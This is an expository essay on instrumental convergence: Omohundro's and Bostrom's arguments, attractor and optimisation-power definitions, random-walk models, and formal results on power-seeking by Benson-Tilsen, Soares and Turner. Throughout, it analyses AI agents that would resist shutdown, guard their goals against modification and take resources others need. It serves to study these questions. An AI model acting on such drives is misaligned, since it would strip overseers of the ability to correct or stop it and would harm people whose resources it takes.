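# Does instrumental convergence require change toward a fixed target?

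## What the question asks

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions by the results it expects from them, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because that helps with something else, as when a couple saves money to buy a house. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with so many final goals that an observer could expect both from an agent without knowing its final goal. Most of the debate concerns artificial intelligence, where the claim implies that a machine with a harmless purpose could still have reason to resist shutdown or to take things that people need.

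The word "convergence" suggests that several things start apart and move together, but it is less obvious what is supposed to move or what has to steer it. Instrumental convergence might require every system to head for one end state that someone specified in advance, or only to lean in some direction, or it might require no particular direction at all. Answering the question requires being clear about what the original claim covered, because its best-known statement is mostly about something that hardly moves.

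### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first widely read form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He listed "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He expected these systems to model their own workings and improve themselves. He also expected them to clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function, which scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. They would try to act rationally by that function and protect it from modification. They would also protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

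His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and so would money for chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) concludes that the robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, he argues that a better algorithm would help the robot for the rest of its future, but a modification that subtly altered its goals would do harm for just as long, judged by its current goals. So the robot has reason to understand itself in detail and get its goals stated clearly before it modifies itself.

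Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional. For example, if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the robot should try to get more resources. The claim that more resources help is a factual premise, and where it is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Omohundro accepts that an agent whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself, but he calls such goals "perverse" and sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

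### Bostrom's two theses

Most later writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation of the idea. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he says some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

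In that statement, Bostrom claims only that agents with a wide range of goals are likely to pursue the convergent values. He also holds that an observer can predict that an agent will pursue these values but not which actions it will take, since a very capable agent might find routes that would never occur to a human. Bostrom describes the values as raising the chances that a goal is achieved. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that an argument of this kind needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that making the goal more probable is only one of the available accounts.

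Bostrom's paper pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly skilled agent could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He grants some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

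The thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't mean giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, would be easy in practice. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He also starts with a claim about possibility, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist in our universe.

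Whether agents can have arbitrary goals has little to do with whether they change arbitrarily. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It doesn't describe how an existing agent's intelligence or goals would change. Bostrom does allow for some changes, such as a mind that wants to be stupid making itself less intelligent. Later in the paper, he lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others. Someone could accept the whole thesis and still believe that real training processes push agents strongly toward a narrow range of combinations, or that they don't push agents in any direction.

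### Three machines and a battery

In an invented example, a paperclip maker, a theorem prover and a robotic gardener are on the same site, where the power fails for eight hours a day. Each has thirty days. Each can start work at once and get the equivalent of twenty full days of power, or spend two days installing batteries and then work without interruption for twenty-eight.

The paperclip maker, at a thousand clips a day, expects to make 28,000 clips with batteries and 20,000 without, so it installs the batteries. The theorem prover, at one theorem a day, expects to prove 28 theorems with batteries and 20 without, so it does the same. The gardener needs its pumps and lamps, and expects 45 of its 50 seedlings to survive with batteries and 20 without, so it also installs the batteries.

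All three machines now secure electricity, though electricity is not part of any of their final goals. Those goals have not become more alike either. The gardener gives paperclips no more weight on day three than it did on day one. Each machine compared two plans against its own unchanged goal, and the same plan came out better for all three.

The agreement also depends on the site. With a reliable grid, the batteries would take two days and gain nothing, so all three machines would skip them. Only the gardener would skip them if its goal were a plot with no equipment on it.

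For choices like these, the thesis as Omohundro and Bostrom state it requires each agent to keep the same goal long enough for a plan to work. Different agents can have different goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with motorists, who have many destinations but nearly all stop for fuel.

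### Why a shared means needs no drive behind it

Omohundro's word "drive" can mislead. Bostrom objected that it suggests a psychological tug, and remarked that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of airplane passengers. They all bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there. It would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets and will probably buy another if offered one. Most would decline a ticket to some other city.

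The entry also puts this in symbols. Let $U_k$ be the utility function of agent $k$, let $\Pi$ be all the policies (plans of action) open to it, and let $X$ be the policies that involve some particular means, such as acquiring resources. The agent picks the policy from which it expects the most utility:

$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

$X$ is convergent if $\pi_k$ falls inside $X$ for most goals $k$. The utility function need not include a term for $X$, so a paperclip maximiser can gather iron and energy without valuing either. It would stop as soon as gathering them produced fewer clips than the alternative, much as a strong chess program guards its pawns for most of a game but gives one up when the sacrifice leads to mate.

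If the pull toward resources comes entirely from the goal, then it exists only in agents that have goals and plan for them. The chess robot's reasons for acquiring resources therefore wouldn't show that machines in general tend to accumulate things. Such a tendency might exist, but it would need another source.

Arbital does mention one case in which a separate drive formed around a useful means. Humans are curious for the sake of it, not only when the facts look useful. The entry traces this to natural selection, which worked for a long time on animals that learned by reinforcement before any of them could plan, and no ancestor chose curiosity for its usefulness.

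### What can have a direction

An agent's choice of means can have a direction, as in the battery example. An agent can also change through learning, which may alter its abilities, its goals or both. A population of systems can change through selection, when some variants persist or get copied more than others, even if no individual member changes.

The gardener can illustrate all of these. Installing batteries because it has worked out that they save seedlings is choice. Suppose its software then adjusts itself after every season, and over ten seasons it comes to care more about tidy rows than about living plants. This is learning, and it has changed the standard the gardener judges by. Now suppose an owner has a thousand gardeners, scraps the ones that run out of power and copies the settings of the rest. After a few rounds, most of the machines stay near their chargers, though none of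 them needs to have worked out why and the owner may never have thought about chargers.

Omohundro told his conference audience that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would "converge on a particular architecture" through learning and self-improvement, which is a claim about how systems change. He later called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" among systems that improve themselves. This is now usually called an attractor, a set of states toward which a process moves from many starting points.

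Omohundro also argued that markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality, because competitors can exploit inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. He argued that a self-improving machine would go further and remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. Bostrom is more doubtful about that last step, because an agent that never expects to face bets that exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping some of them, and fixing them takes effort.

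Even if Omohundro is right, a pull toward rationality affects how well agents pursue their goals and leaves open which goals they have. Other writers have considered changes in the goals themselves. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* starts from the observation that most learning systems today have fixed aims that someone else gave them. An agent's aims could instead change fundamentally during its lifetime, in which case its designers would have to shape the process that guides the change. According to *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, agents that are willing to revise their goals and have a definite procedure for doing so show a "directed flow" through the space of possible goals. The essay also notes that agents with some goals disappear faster than agents with others, which is again a form of selection.

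A planner can choose a means because it is useful, and a useful means can also spread through a population. In an essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2014, John Danaher compared instrumental convergence with convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar designs, and with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks". But the classical argument for instrumental convergence relies on a constant goal by which the agent ranks its plans. Learning may change that goal halfway through, and a population under selection may contain no goal of the relevant kind, so whether the conclusion carries over has to be argued separately for learning and for selection.

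### Where the disagreement lies

Remmelt Ellen has argued this point most forcefully, building on Forrest Landry's work. They claim that selection pushes self-maintaining machinery toward effects that meet its own physical needs, and call this substrate-needs convergence. Ellen attributes instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the system for explicit goals, but substrate-needs convergence to selection for implicit needs, with no predefined goal. In *The Control Problem* he writes that the outputs of such machinery will "iteratively select" for the conditions its hardware needs, which include a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than humans can survive.

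If that is right, there can be convergence without a target. A critic could reply that Ellen uses "convergence" in a different sense from Bostrom. In Bostrom's thesis, the plans of separate agents coincide, whereas in Ellen's, the effects of a changing population drift toward one set of physical conditions. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

One possible answer is that convergence needs a fixed target, so systems changing without a specified end state would diverge. Another is that a bias toward some region is enough, as rainwater collects in a valley that nobody chose for it. Anyone who gives this second answer needs to explain where the bias comes from and how strong it is compared with whatever people do to counteract it.

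The last possibility is that arbitrary change, which favours no direction over any other, would be enough. As a claim about goals, this is probably the weakest possibility, since there is no obvious reason why goals that change at random should converge. It is harder to dismiss as a claim about means, because an agent whose goal changed from making paperclips to proving theorems to growing seedlings might want the batteries for each one.

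## Fixed targets, directed change and arbitrary change

A process converges when many starting points lead to a smaller set of end points. Bostrom's thesis uses a different sense of convergence, in which agents can keep different goals forever and still choose the same means. Learning and selection are processes, so a claim that either converges must use the first sense. Mathematicians have exact terms for that sense, and some writers on AI have tried to define when a converging process counts as optimisation.

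### Points, cycles and drifts

A ball rolling in a bowl, with a little friction, ends at the bottom wherever it starts. The bottom is a fixed point, because a ball at rest there stays there. Other processes settle into a set of many states and keep moving among them. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In winter the temperature of the house never stops changing, but whether the house starts cold or hot, its temperature ends up repeating the same cycle between those two values.

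The bottom of the bowl and the loop of temperatures are both attractors. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, complained that the word had been around for some twenty years without any agreement on its definition, and he offered his own. Let $f$ be the rule that turns each state into the next, and let $\omega(x)$ be the set of states to which the sequence $x, f(x), f(f(x)), \dots$ keeps coming arbitrarily close. A closed set of states $A$ is an attractor if it meets two conditions:

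- The starting points $x$ for which $\omega(x)$ lies inside $A$ have positive measure, so a randomly chosen start has some chance of ending up there.
- No smaller closed set inside $A$ draws in the same starting points (give or take a set of measure zero), so $A$ has no idle parts.

Those starting points make up the basin of attraction, which Weisstein's *Basin of Attraction* defines as the initial conditions that evolve to a particular attractor. Neither of Milnor's conditions involves a goal or a designer. An attractor can contain any number of states.

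An attractor can also be as large as its own basin, but convergence needs one that is smaller. Milnor's example is a circle that turns by an irrational fraction of a full turn at each step. Every point on it eventually passes close to every other, so the attractor is the whole circle and draws in nothing from outside. The same holds for any rule that preserves measure, meaning roughly that it never squeezes a region of states into a smaller one. Under Milnor's definition, every smooth system on a bounded space has at least one attractor, so learning that a system has one isn't informative.

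A steady drift has a direction but no final value. If the rule is to add one to a number at each step, the number grows forever. On the ordinary number line this rule has no attractor, and two numbers that start fifty apart both increase but stay fifty apart. Milnor fits this case into his scheme by adding a point at infinity to the line, which is then the only attractor. If an agent could always use more resources, its holdings might grow in the same way, without approaching a final amount.

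### Counting the outcomes that would have been as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how well a process has steered. It takes a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a measure of how much of the space each set of outcomes takes up. With finitely many outcomes, one can simply count. Let $X$ be the set of possible outcomes and $x$ the one that the process reached. The optimisation power, in bits, is

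$$-\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in X : y \text{ is at least as preferred as } x\}|}{|X|}$$

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, so an outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

The measure doesn't require a single target. Every outcome ranked at least as high as the actual one counts as a hit, so the target region shrinks as the process does better. But someone has to supply the ordering, and a suitable ordering can make any outcome look like a success. For example, thirty coin flips produce some string of heads and tails, and they score 30 bits if the ordering ranks that exact string above all others. *Defining optimization* raises the same difficulty for processes in general,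 since one could describe any trajectory as optimising for exactly the outcome it reached.

Yudkowsky answered that attributing preferences to something should shorten the description of events. If a coin always lands heads, for example, saying that it *wants* to land heads adds nothing. Attributing preferences becomes useful when an observer can disturb a system so that its intermediate steps are hard to predict, but can still predict where it will end up.

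The measure also depends on a baseline of what would have happened without optimisation. The usual explanation of a one-in-a-million result is that doing as well would take a million random tries, but *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it isn't clear what a random try is. Readers of Yudkowsky's original post also complained that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts. A search that finds a one-in-a-million solution after two million guesses gets the same 20 bits as a method that finds it directly.

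### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint looks at how a system responds to interference, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable its final state is.

His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1.0, then repeatedly measures how far the square of the guess is from two and adjusts the guess slightly to reduce the error. If someone stops the program halfway, overwrites the current guess with another number and lets it continue, the intermediate values will be different, but the program will still arrive at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed this way.

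The definition excludes many systems. If someone nudges a billiard ball while the others are still moving, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, with no tendency toward the one they would otherwise have reached. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small region, but they were there to begin with, and a molecule that gets out doesn't return. For this case, Flint adds the requirement missing from Milnor's definition, that the target set be smaller than the basin.

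"Target" is a slightly misleading word here, because Flint doesn't mean that anything in the system represents the target states or tries to reach them. He writes that optimising systems "are not something that are designed but are discovered", since the world is full of basins that nobody made. He also counts the person who wants money as an optimising system, although a bank balance has no upper limit, so there is a gradient but no fixed point.

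It is less clear how small the target set must be. Flint considers whether the whole universe is an optimising system, because it moves toward maximum disorder. He decides that it isn't, or is at best an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already close to maximum disorder. That seems right, but it means that whether something counts as an optimising system depends on how one measures the space of states, and this measurement can be manipulated. For example, one could add a thousand dummy variables to the description of any process, with a rule that sets them all to zero after each step. This would make the basin enormous without enlarging the target set, so a trivial process would look like a powerful optimiser.

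Every basin also has an edge, and a ball outside it rolls somewhere else. Similarly, a robust system can still fail if something pushes it far enough. For alignment, the question is whether there is a basin of attraction around it and, if so, how far away the edge is.

### A ball, a thermostat and a tree

Gravity and friction bring the ball to the bottom of its bowl, which makes this an optimising system on Flint's definition, though a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if there is a barrier halfway down or someone reshapes the ball into a cube. Adding a robot with instructions to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust to barriers, because the robot could lift the ball over them. It also makes the system more fragile in another way, because changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable the robot or make it send the ball uphill.

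We can score the ball in bits by dividing the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and ranking lower patches as better. If the baseline is a random patch, a ball in the lowest patch scores 10 bits. If the baseline includes gravity, the ball scores 0 bits because it would have ended up there anyway. Yudkowsky's own test for attributing preferences suggests not attributing any to the ball, since "balls roll downhill" predicts everything that a desire to be at the bottom would predict.

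The thermostat is the only one of the three with a fixed target in the strict sense of an end state specified in advance, because somebody set its dial. Even so, the temperature settles into a repeating cycle rather than at a single point. It recovers after someone opens a window for ten minutes, but not if the window stays open on a night too cold for the heater to keep up. If every temperature from 0 to 40 degrees is equally likely by default, and anything between 19 and 21 is equally good, the thermostat scores about 4.3 bits, because the band is a twentieth of the range. If the baseline is instead an unheated house that is within the band for one winter hour in a thousand, the same thermostat scores about 10 bits.

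A tree has no dial that sets its target. Flint treats its target set as all the states in which it has grown to full size, with every arrangement of branches and leaves that its biology, soil and air allow. Cutting off a branch changes which of those states the tree will reach but doesn't stop it from reaching one, and many trees that are cut down will grow a new trunk from the stump. A tree also has no separate part that steers the rest. Its DNA doesn't fit that description, because each cell has its own copy and DNA does nothing without the machinery around it.

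Yudkowsky's measure would give the tree an enormous score if we ranked arrangements of atoms by the size of the living tree they contain. But that ranking comes from the observer, and nothing in the tree corresponds to it as plainly as the dial corresponds to 20 degrees.

Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would leave it just as good at optimising but for a different target. A robot that moves a vase to one place needs only a few altered memory cells to move it to another. A thermostat is similar to the robot, since a small turn of the dial changes its target. Redirecting the ball would require reshaping the bowl, and giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. A stored target therefore makes a system easy to redirect, but a system can change in a particular direction without one, as the ball and the tree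 do.

### A walk of 1,000 steps

A random walk makes it possible to put numbers on arbitrary and directed change. In an invented example, a walker starts at zero and takes 1,000 steps of one unit, each up or down. MathWorld's *Random Walk--1-Dimensional* gives the formulas. With $N$ steps and a chance $p$ of stepping up, the average number of upward steps is $pN$, with variance $Np(1-p)$. The final position is the number of steps up minus the number down, so its mean and standard deviation are

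$$\mu = N(2p-1), \qquad \sigma = 2\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 32. With $p = 0.55$ the mean is 100 and the standard deviation barely changes. A small bias is hard to see in any short stretch of the walk. Over twenty steps, it shifts the mean by only two units, while the standard deviation is more than four. But the mean grows in proportion to the number of steps and the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the mean eventually exceeds the standard deviation.

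If the walk instead has no bias but has a wall at zero, a walker at zero always steps up. The mean final position then equals the average distance from zero of an ordinary unbiased walk, which is about $\sqrt{2N/\pi}$ after $N$ steps, or 25 after 1,000. Away from the wall, the walker is as likely to step down as up, so the whole rise comes from steps taken at the wall. Each of these raises the walker by one unit, and a walk of 1,000 steps includes about 25 of them on average.

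A walk can also be biased toward a fixed point, here zero. The walker has a 55% chance of stepping toward zero from either side, and an even chance of going either way at zero. The table shows the results of all four walks after 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

| Walk | Mean, 1,000 steps | Standard deviation | Mean, 100,000 steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 32 | 0 | 316 |
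| 55% up | 100 | 31 | 10,000 | 315 |
| No bias, wall at zero | 25 | 19 | 252 | 191 |
| 55% toward zero | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Only the walk with a bias toward zero converges. A walker who starts at 100 or minus 100 reaches zero in about 1,000 steps on average and then stays near it, at an average distance of five. With the upward bias, the walkers all move upward and spread out. The wall also produces a trend, but a much slower one, and those walkers spread out too.

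The walks also show that Yudkowsky's measure gives a lucky walker the same score as a biased one that finishes in the same place. With higher positions preferred and the unbiased walk as the baseline, a walker who finishes at 100 scores about 10 bits, because about one unbiased walk in 1,150 ends at 100 or above. Telling bias from luck takes repeated walks or a disturbance of the kind Flint has in mind. If the walker who is drawn to zero is moved fifty units away, it will come back. If the one with the upward bias is moved fifty units down, it will carry on upwards, on average fifty units behind where it would have been.

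### Passive and driven trends

Palaeontologists encountered the problem of the wall well before anyone applied it to AI. Today's organisms are on average larger and more complex than the earliest ones. Stephen Jay Gould argued in his book *Full House* (1996) that the trend in complexity could arise without evolution pushing lineages toward it. *Has biological progress had too much to drink*, a blog post about the book, retells his analogy of a drunk who staggers out of a bar. The drunk's steps are random, but the wall of the bar blocks one side, so given enough time he ends up in the gutter on the other. The wall stands for the least complexity a living thing can have. Life began near that minimum, so it could only spread toward greater complexity.

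The biologist Daniel McShea made the distinction more precise in 1994. As *Evolutionary Trends* summarises it, a trend is driven if the forces on different lineages mostly point the same way, and passive if they point in more than one direction. The walk with a 55% chance of going up produces a driven trend, and the unbiased walk with a wall produces a passive one.

The upward bias and the wall both raise the average, so the minimum is a better way to distinguish them. Suppose 1,000 walkers each take 10,000 steps. With the upward bias, even the lowest walker will probably be above 600. With a wall and no bias, about eight will be at zero. Bacteria still exist, which fits a passive trend, though some driven trends also leave the minimum unchanged.

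In a driven trend, a lineage that has already gone a long way is likely to go further, whereas in a passive trend, a lineage far from the wall is as likely to turn back as to go on. Fossil horses show how easily the two can be confused. Their size hardly changed for the first 35 million years or so, and after that some lineages grew while others shrank, yet textbooks long presented their history as a steady increase in size. The large-bodied *Equus* happened to survive, but if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the sole survivor, hardly anyone would have noticed a trend toward larger size.

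In a passive trend, natural selection can create the wall by removing any organism that falls below a workable size. A driven trend can come from the way organisms develop, without selection favouring it. So calling a trend passive or driven doesn't identify its cause. For populations under selection, the Price equation separates some of the causes.

Individual steps can tend in one direction while the overall trend goes in the other. *Distinguishing passive and driven trait evolution* (2025) fitted a model with both passive and driven change to the body masses of living mammals. It detected a driven tendency toward *smaller* bodies, together with passive spreading above a lower limit on mass, even though the average, the most common and the largest body mass all rose over time. This result is inferred from a model that doesn't use the mammals' family tree, so it isn't a direct record of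 what happened in each lineage.

The effect is easy to reproduce in the invented walk. If the wall is put back at zero and the walker has a 55% chance of stepping down everywhere else, its average position still rises from a start at zero, then levels off at about five. An observer who saw only the rise would guess that the walker was biased upward.

### How much asymmetry convergence needs

Convergence requires some asymmetry, because change that favours no direction over any other, in a space with no edges, doesn't converge. For example, if a ring of 100 sites starts with ten walkers on each, and every walker is equally likely to step either way, then at each step a site loses all its walkers and gains an average of five from each neighbour. On average, the walkers stay evenly spread however long the process runs.

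Direction alone isn't enough to make the walkers gather either. If every walker on the ring has a 55% chance of going clockwise, each site gains an average of 5.5 walkers from one neighbour and 4.5 from the other, which is still ten, so the crowd circulates without gathering. Walkers collect at a point only if the bias varies around the ring, so that those on one side of the point tend to move clockwise and those on the other side anticlockwise.

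Change without a directional bias can also lead to the same state from every starting point, if that state is easy to enter and impossible to leave. Gould's drunk staggers between a wall and a gutter, and stays in the gutter once he falls in. Between them, he is equally likely to step either way, but he eventually reaches the gutter wherever he starts. If the gutter is 30 steps from the wall, this takes an average of 900 steps when he starts at the wall, and fewer when he starts closer to the gutter.

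So convergence of a process doesn't require a fixed target, since the definitions don't include that condition. Nor does it require a single end point, as the tree and the thermostat show. Arbitrary change can be enough for a process to converge only if something other than the steps supplies the asymmetry, and then the process as a whole favours some directions over others.

Whether a change favours a direction depends on how it is measured. Suppose a machine's energy store is equally likely to double or halve each day. Measured in doublings, the store is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so the change favours neither direction. Measured in kilowatt-hours, a store of 100 becomes either 200 or 50, for an average of 125, so the expected amount grows by a quarter every day. Goals, unlike energy, have no agreed unit, so anyone who says that an agent's goals change arbitrarily has to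 explain which goals count as equally far from the present one, and in which directions.

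## Why different goals can call for the same means

Several writers have tried to prove that agents with different goals will choose the same means, or that they do so less often than people assume. Such a proof requires an environment, a set of possible goals and a rule for how an agent picks actions given its goal. The main results all keep the environment and the agent's own goal constant while the agent acts. They differ in which goals they count and what a goal can be about, and these differences cause much of the disagreement about their conclusions.

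### A universe divided into regions

Some critics of Omohundro argued that a powerful AI system with no interest in humans would leave them alone, since there is plenty of matter and energy elsewhere. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to test that argument.

The universe in their model consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent takes one action in each region and divides its resources among the regions. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce more of them. Energy and matter count as resources, but so does a technology, because some actions become possible only once the agent has it. When the agent stops, it scores the final state $s_i$ of each region and adds up the scores:

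$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares informally describe a system "pursuing some fixed goal", and in the model the function $U$ never changes. The theorems put few restrictions on $U$ apart from how much the agent cares about the region in question.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. It acts there only for the sake of other regions. Suppose taking resources from the region soon yields more than it uses up, as building a solar panel does, and the agent can spare what it needs to start. Then at least one of its best strategies takes resources from that region. If the extra resources also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best strategies do. An agent that cares a little about the region will still take them if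 the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference the region's own state could make to its score.

The paper includes a toy version called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields a unit of energy and permanently leaves an X in that cell. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0.

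In an invented example, there are two rows of four cells, and changing one cell requires burning another. Three agents care only about the first row, which reads 0101. One wants as many 1s in it as possible and another wants as many 0s, so each needs to change two cells. An agent that uses only the first row has to burn one of the wrong cells to change the other, which leaves three of the four cells as it wants them. If it burns two cells of the second row instead, it gets all four. Both agents therefore burn cells in the second row, one to reach 1111 and the other to reach 0000. The third agent wants the first row to stay exactly as it is, so it has no reason to burn the second row or to spare it.

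The agent in the paper wants 1s in many regions. If those regions start with enough 0s, it burns every cell, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. In a region it does care about, it still burns nearly every cell or sets it to 1. Inhabitants with other preferences about the cells would lose in both cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a similar conclusion about trade, which some critics had offered as a reason to expect intelligent machines to behave well. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking the goods, so a sufficiently powerful agent might stop trading.

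In the model, however, the agent acts in every region at every step, so taking resources in one region takes no time or attention away from its work in another. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would delay the delivery.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit other simplifications in their model. Its agent searches through every strategy for the best one, which real agents can't do. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so they argue that anyone who expects an indifferent agent to ignore the Earth must show that collecting this energy would use more resources than it yields. That is a fair reply to someone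 who thinks abundant resources elsewhere are enough to protect us, but it doesn't establish that real agents will be indifferent.

### Counting reward functions

Another approach is to count how many possible goals favour each action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does this for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. These have a finite set of states, and each action takes the agent from one state to another, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

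They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, taken over many reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward that an agent can collect starting from $s$. The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an inescapable state such as shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either remain or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

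This average depends on which reward functions go into it. If they all rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would be the most powerful state. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the rearranged versions favour each action.

In an invented example, an agent must either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among making paperclips, proving theorems and growing seedlings. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways.

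| Outcome with the highest reward | Number of orderings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Shut down |
| Paperclips | 6 | Stay on |
| Theorems | 6 | Stay on |
| Seedlings | 6 | Stay on |

So 18 of the 24 orderings, or three quarters, favour staying on. If staying on led to nine outcomes instead of three, the share would rise to nine tenths.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the futures open after one include a copy of all the futures open after the other, differing only in the names of the states. Then, for any reward function and discount rate, the action with more futures is better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among the states as the other action. These models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads to no other state, so staying on tends to be better under more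 rearrangements.

"At least as many" allows for ties, which do occur. An agent with a discount rate of zero cares only about the next state, so it has no use for options that come later. The tendency to stay on also depends on whether the agent can steer toward the outcome it prefers, not only on how many outcomes staying on allows. If staying on in the invented case led to one of the three outcomes at random, the agent would compare the reward for shutdown with the average of the other three rewards. Shutdown would be better whenever its own reward was 4 or 3, which is true in 12 of the 24 orderings, so the tendency to stay on would disappear.

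### Procedures that can be retargeted

Real systems seldom find an optimal policy, and training a system on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward in new situations. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They describe a decision procedure by $p(X \mid \theta)$, the probability that it picks an outcome from the set $X$ when its setting is $\theta$. The setting could be a utility function, the reward function that engineers use in training, or a number on a dial.

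A procedure is retargetable from a set $A$ to a set $B$ if, whenever a setting makes it favour $A$, a rearrangement of that setting makes it favour $B$. Suppose that $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same new setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least $n$ times as many make the procedure favour $B$ as make it favour $A$.

In the four-outcome case, each of the six orderings that favour shutdown can be turned into three that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for paperclips, theorems or seedlings. No two swaps give the same ordering, so the six produce 18.

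Turner and Tadepalli reduce the video game *Pac-Man* to three outcomes, in which the player dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. A utility maximiser avoids the ghost in four of the six ways of assigning three different utilities to these outcomes. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6, and chooses death only if the number is 1, also counts as retargetable. So does a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random, since it is always more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost. A procedure that always chooses death doesn't qualify, because no setting makes it choose a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to the opening move of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where four of the five actions are something other than "down", and they speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

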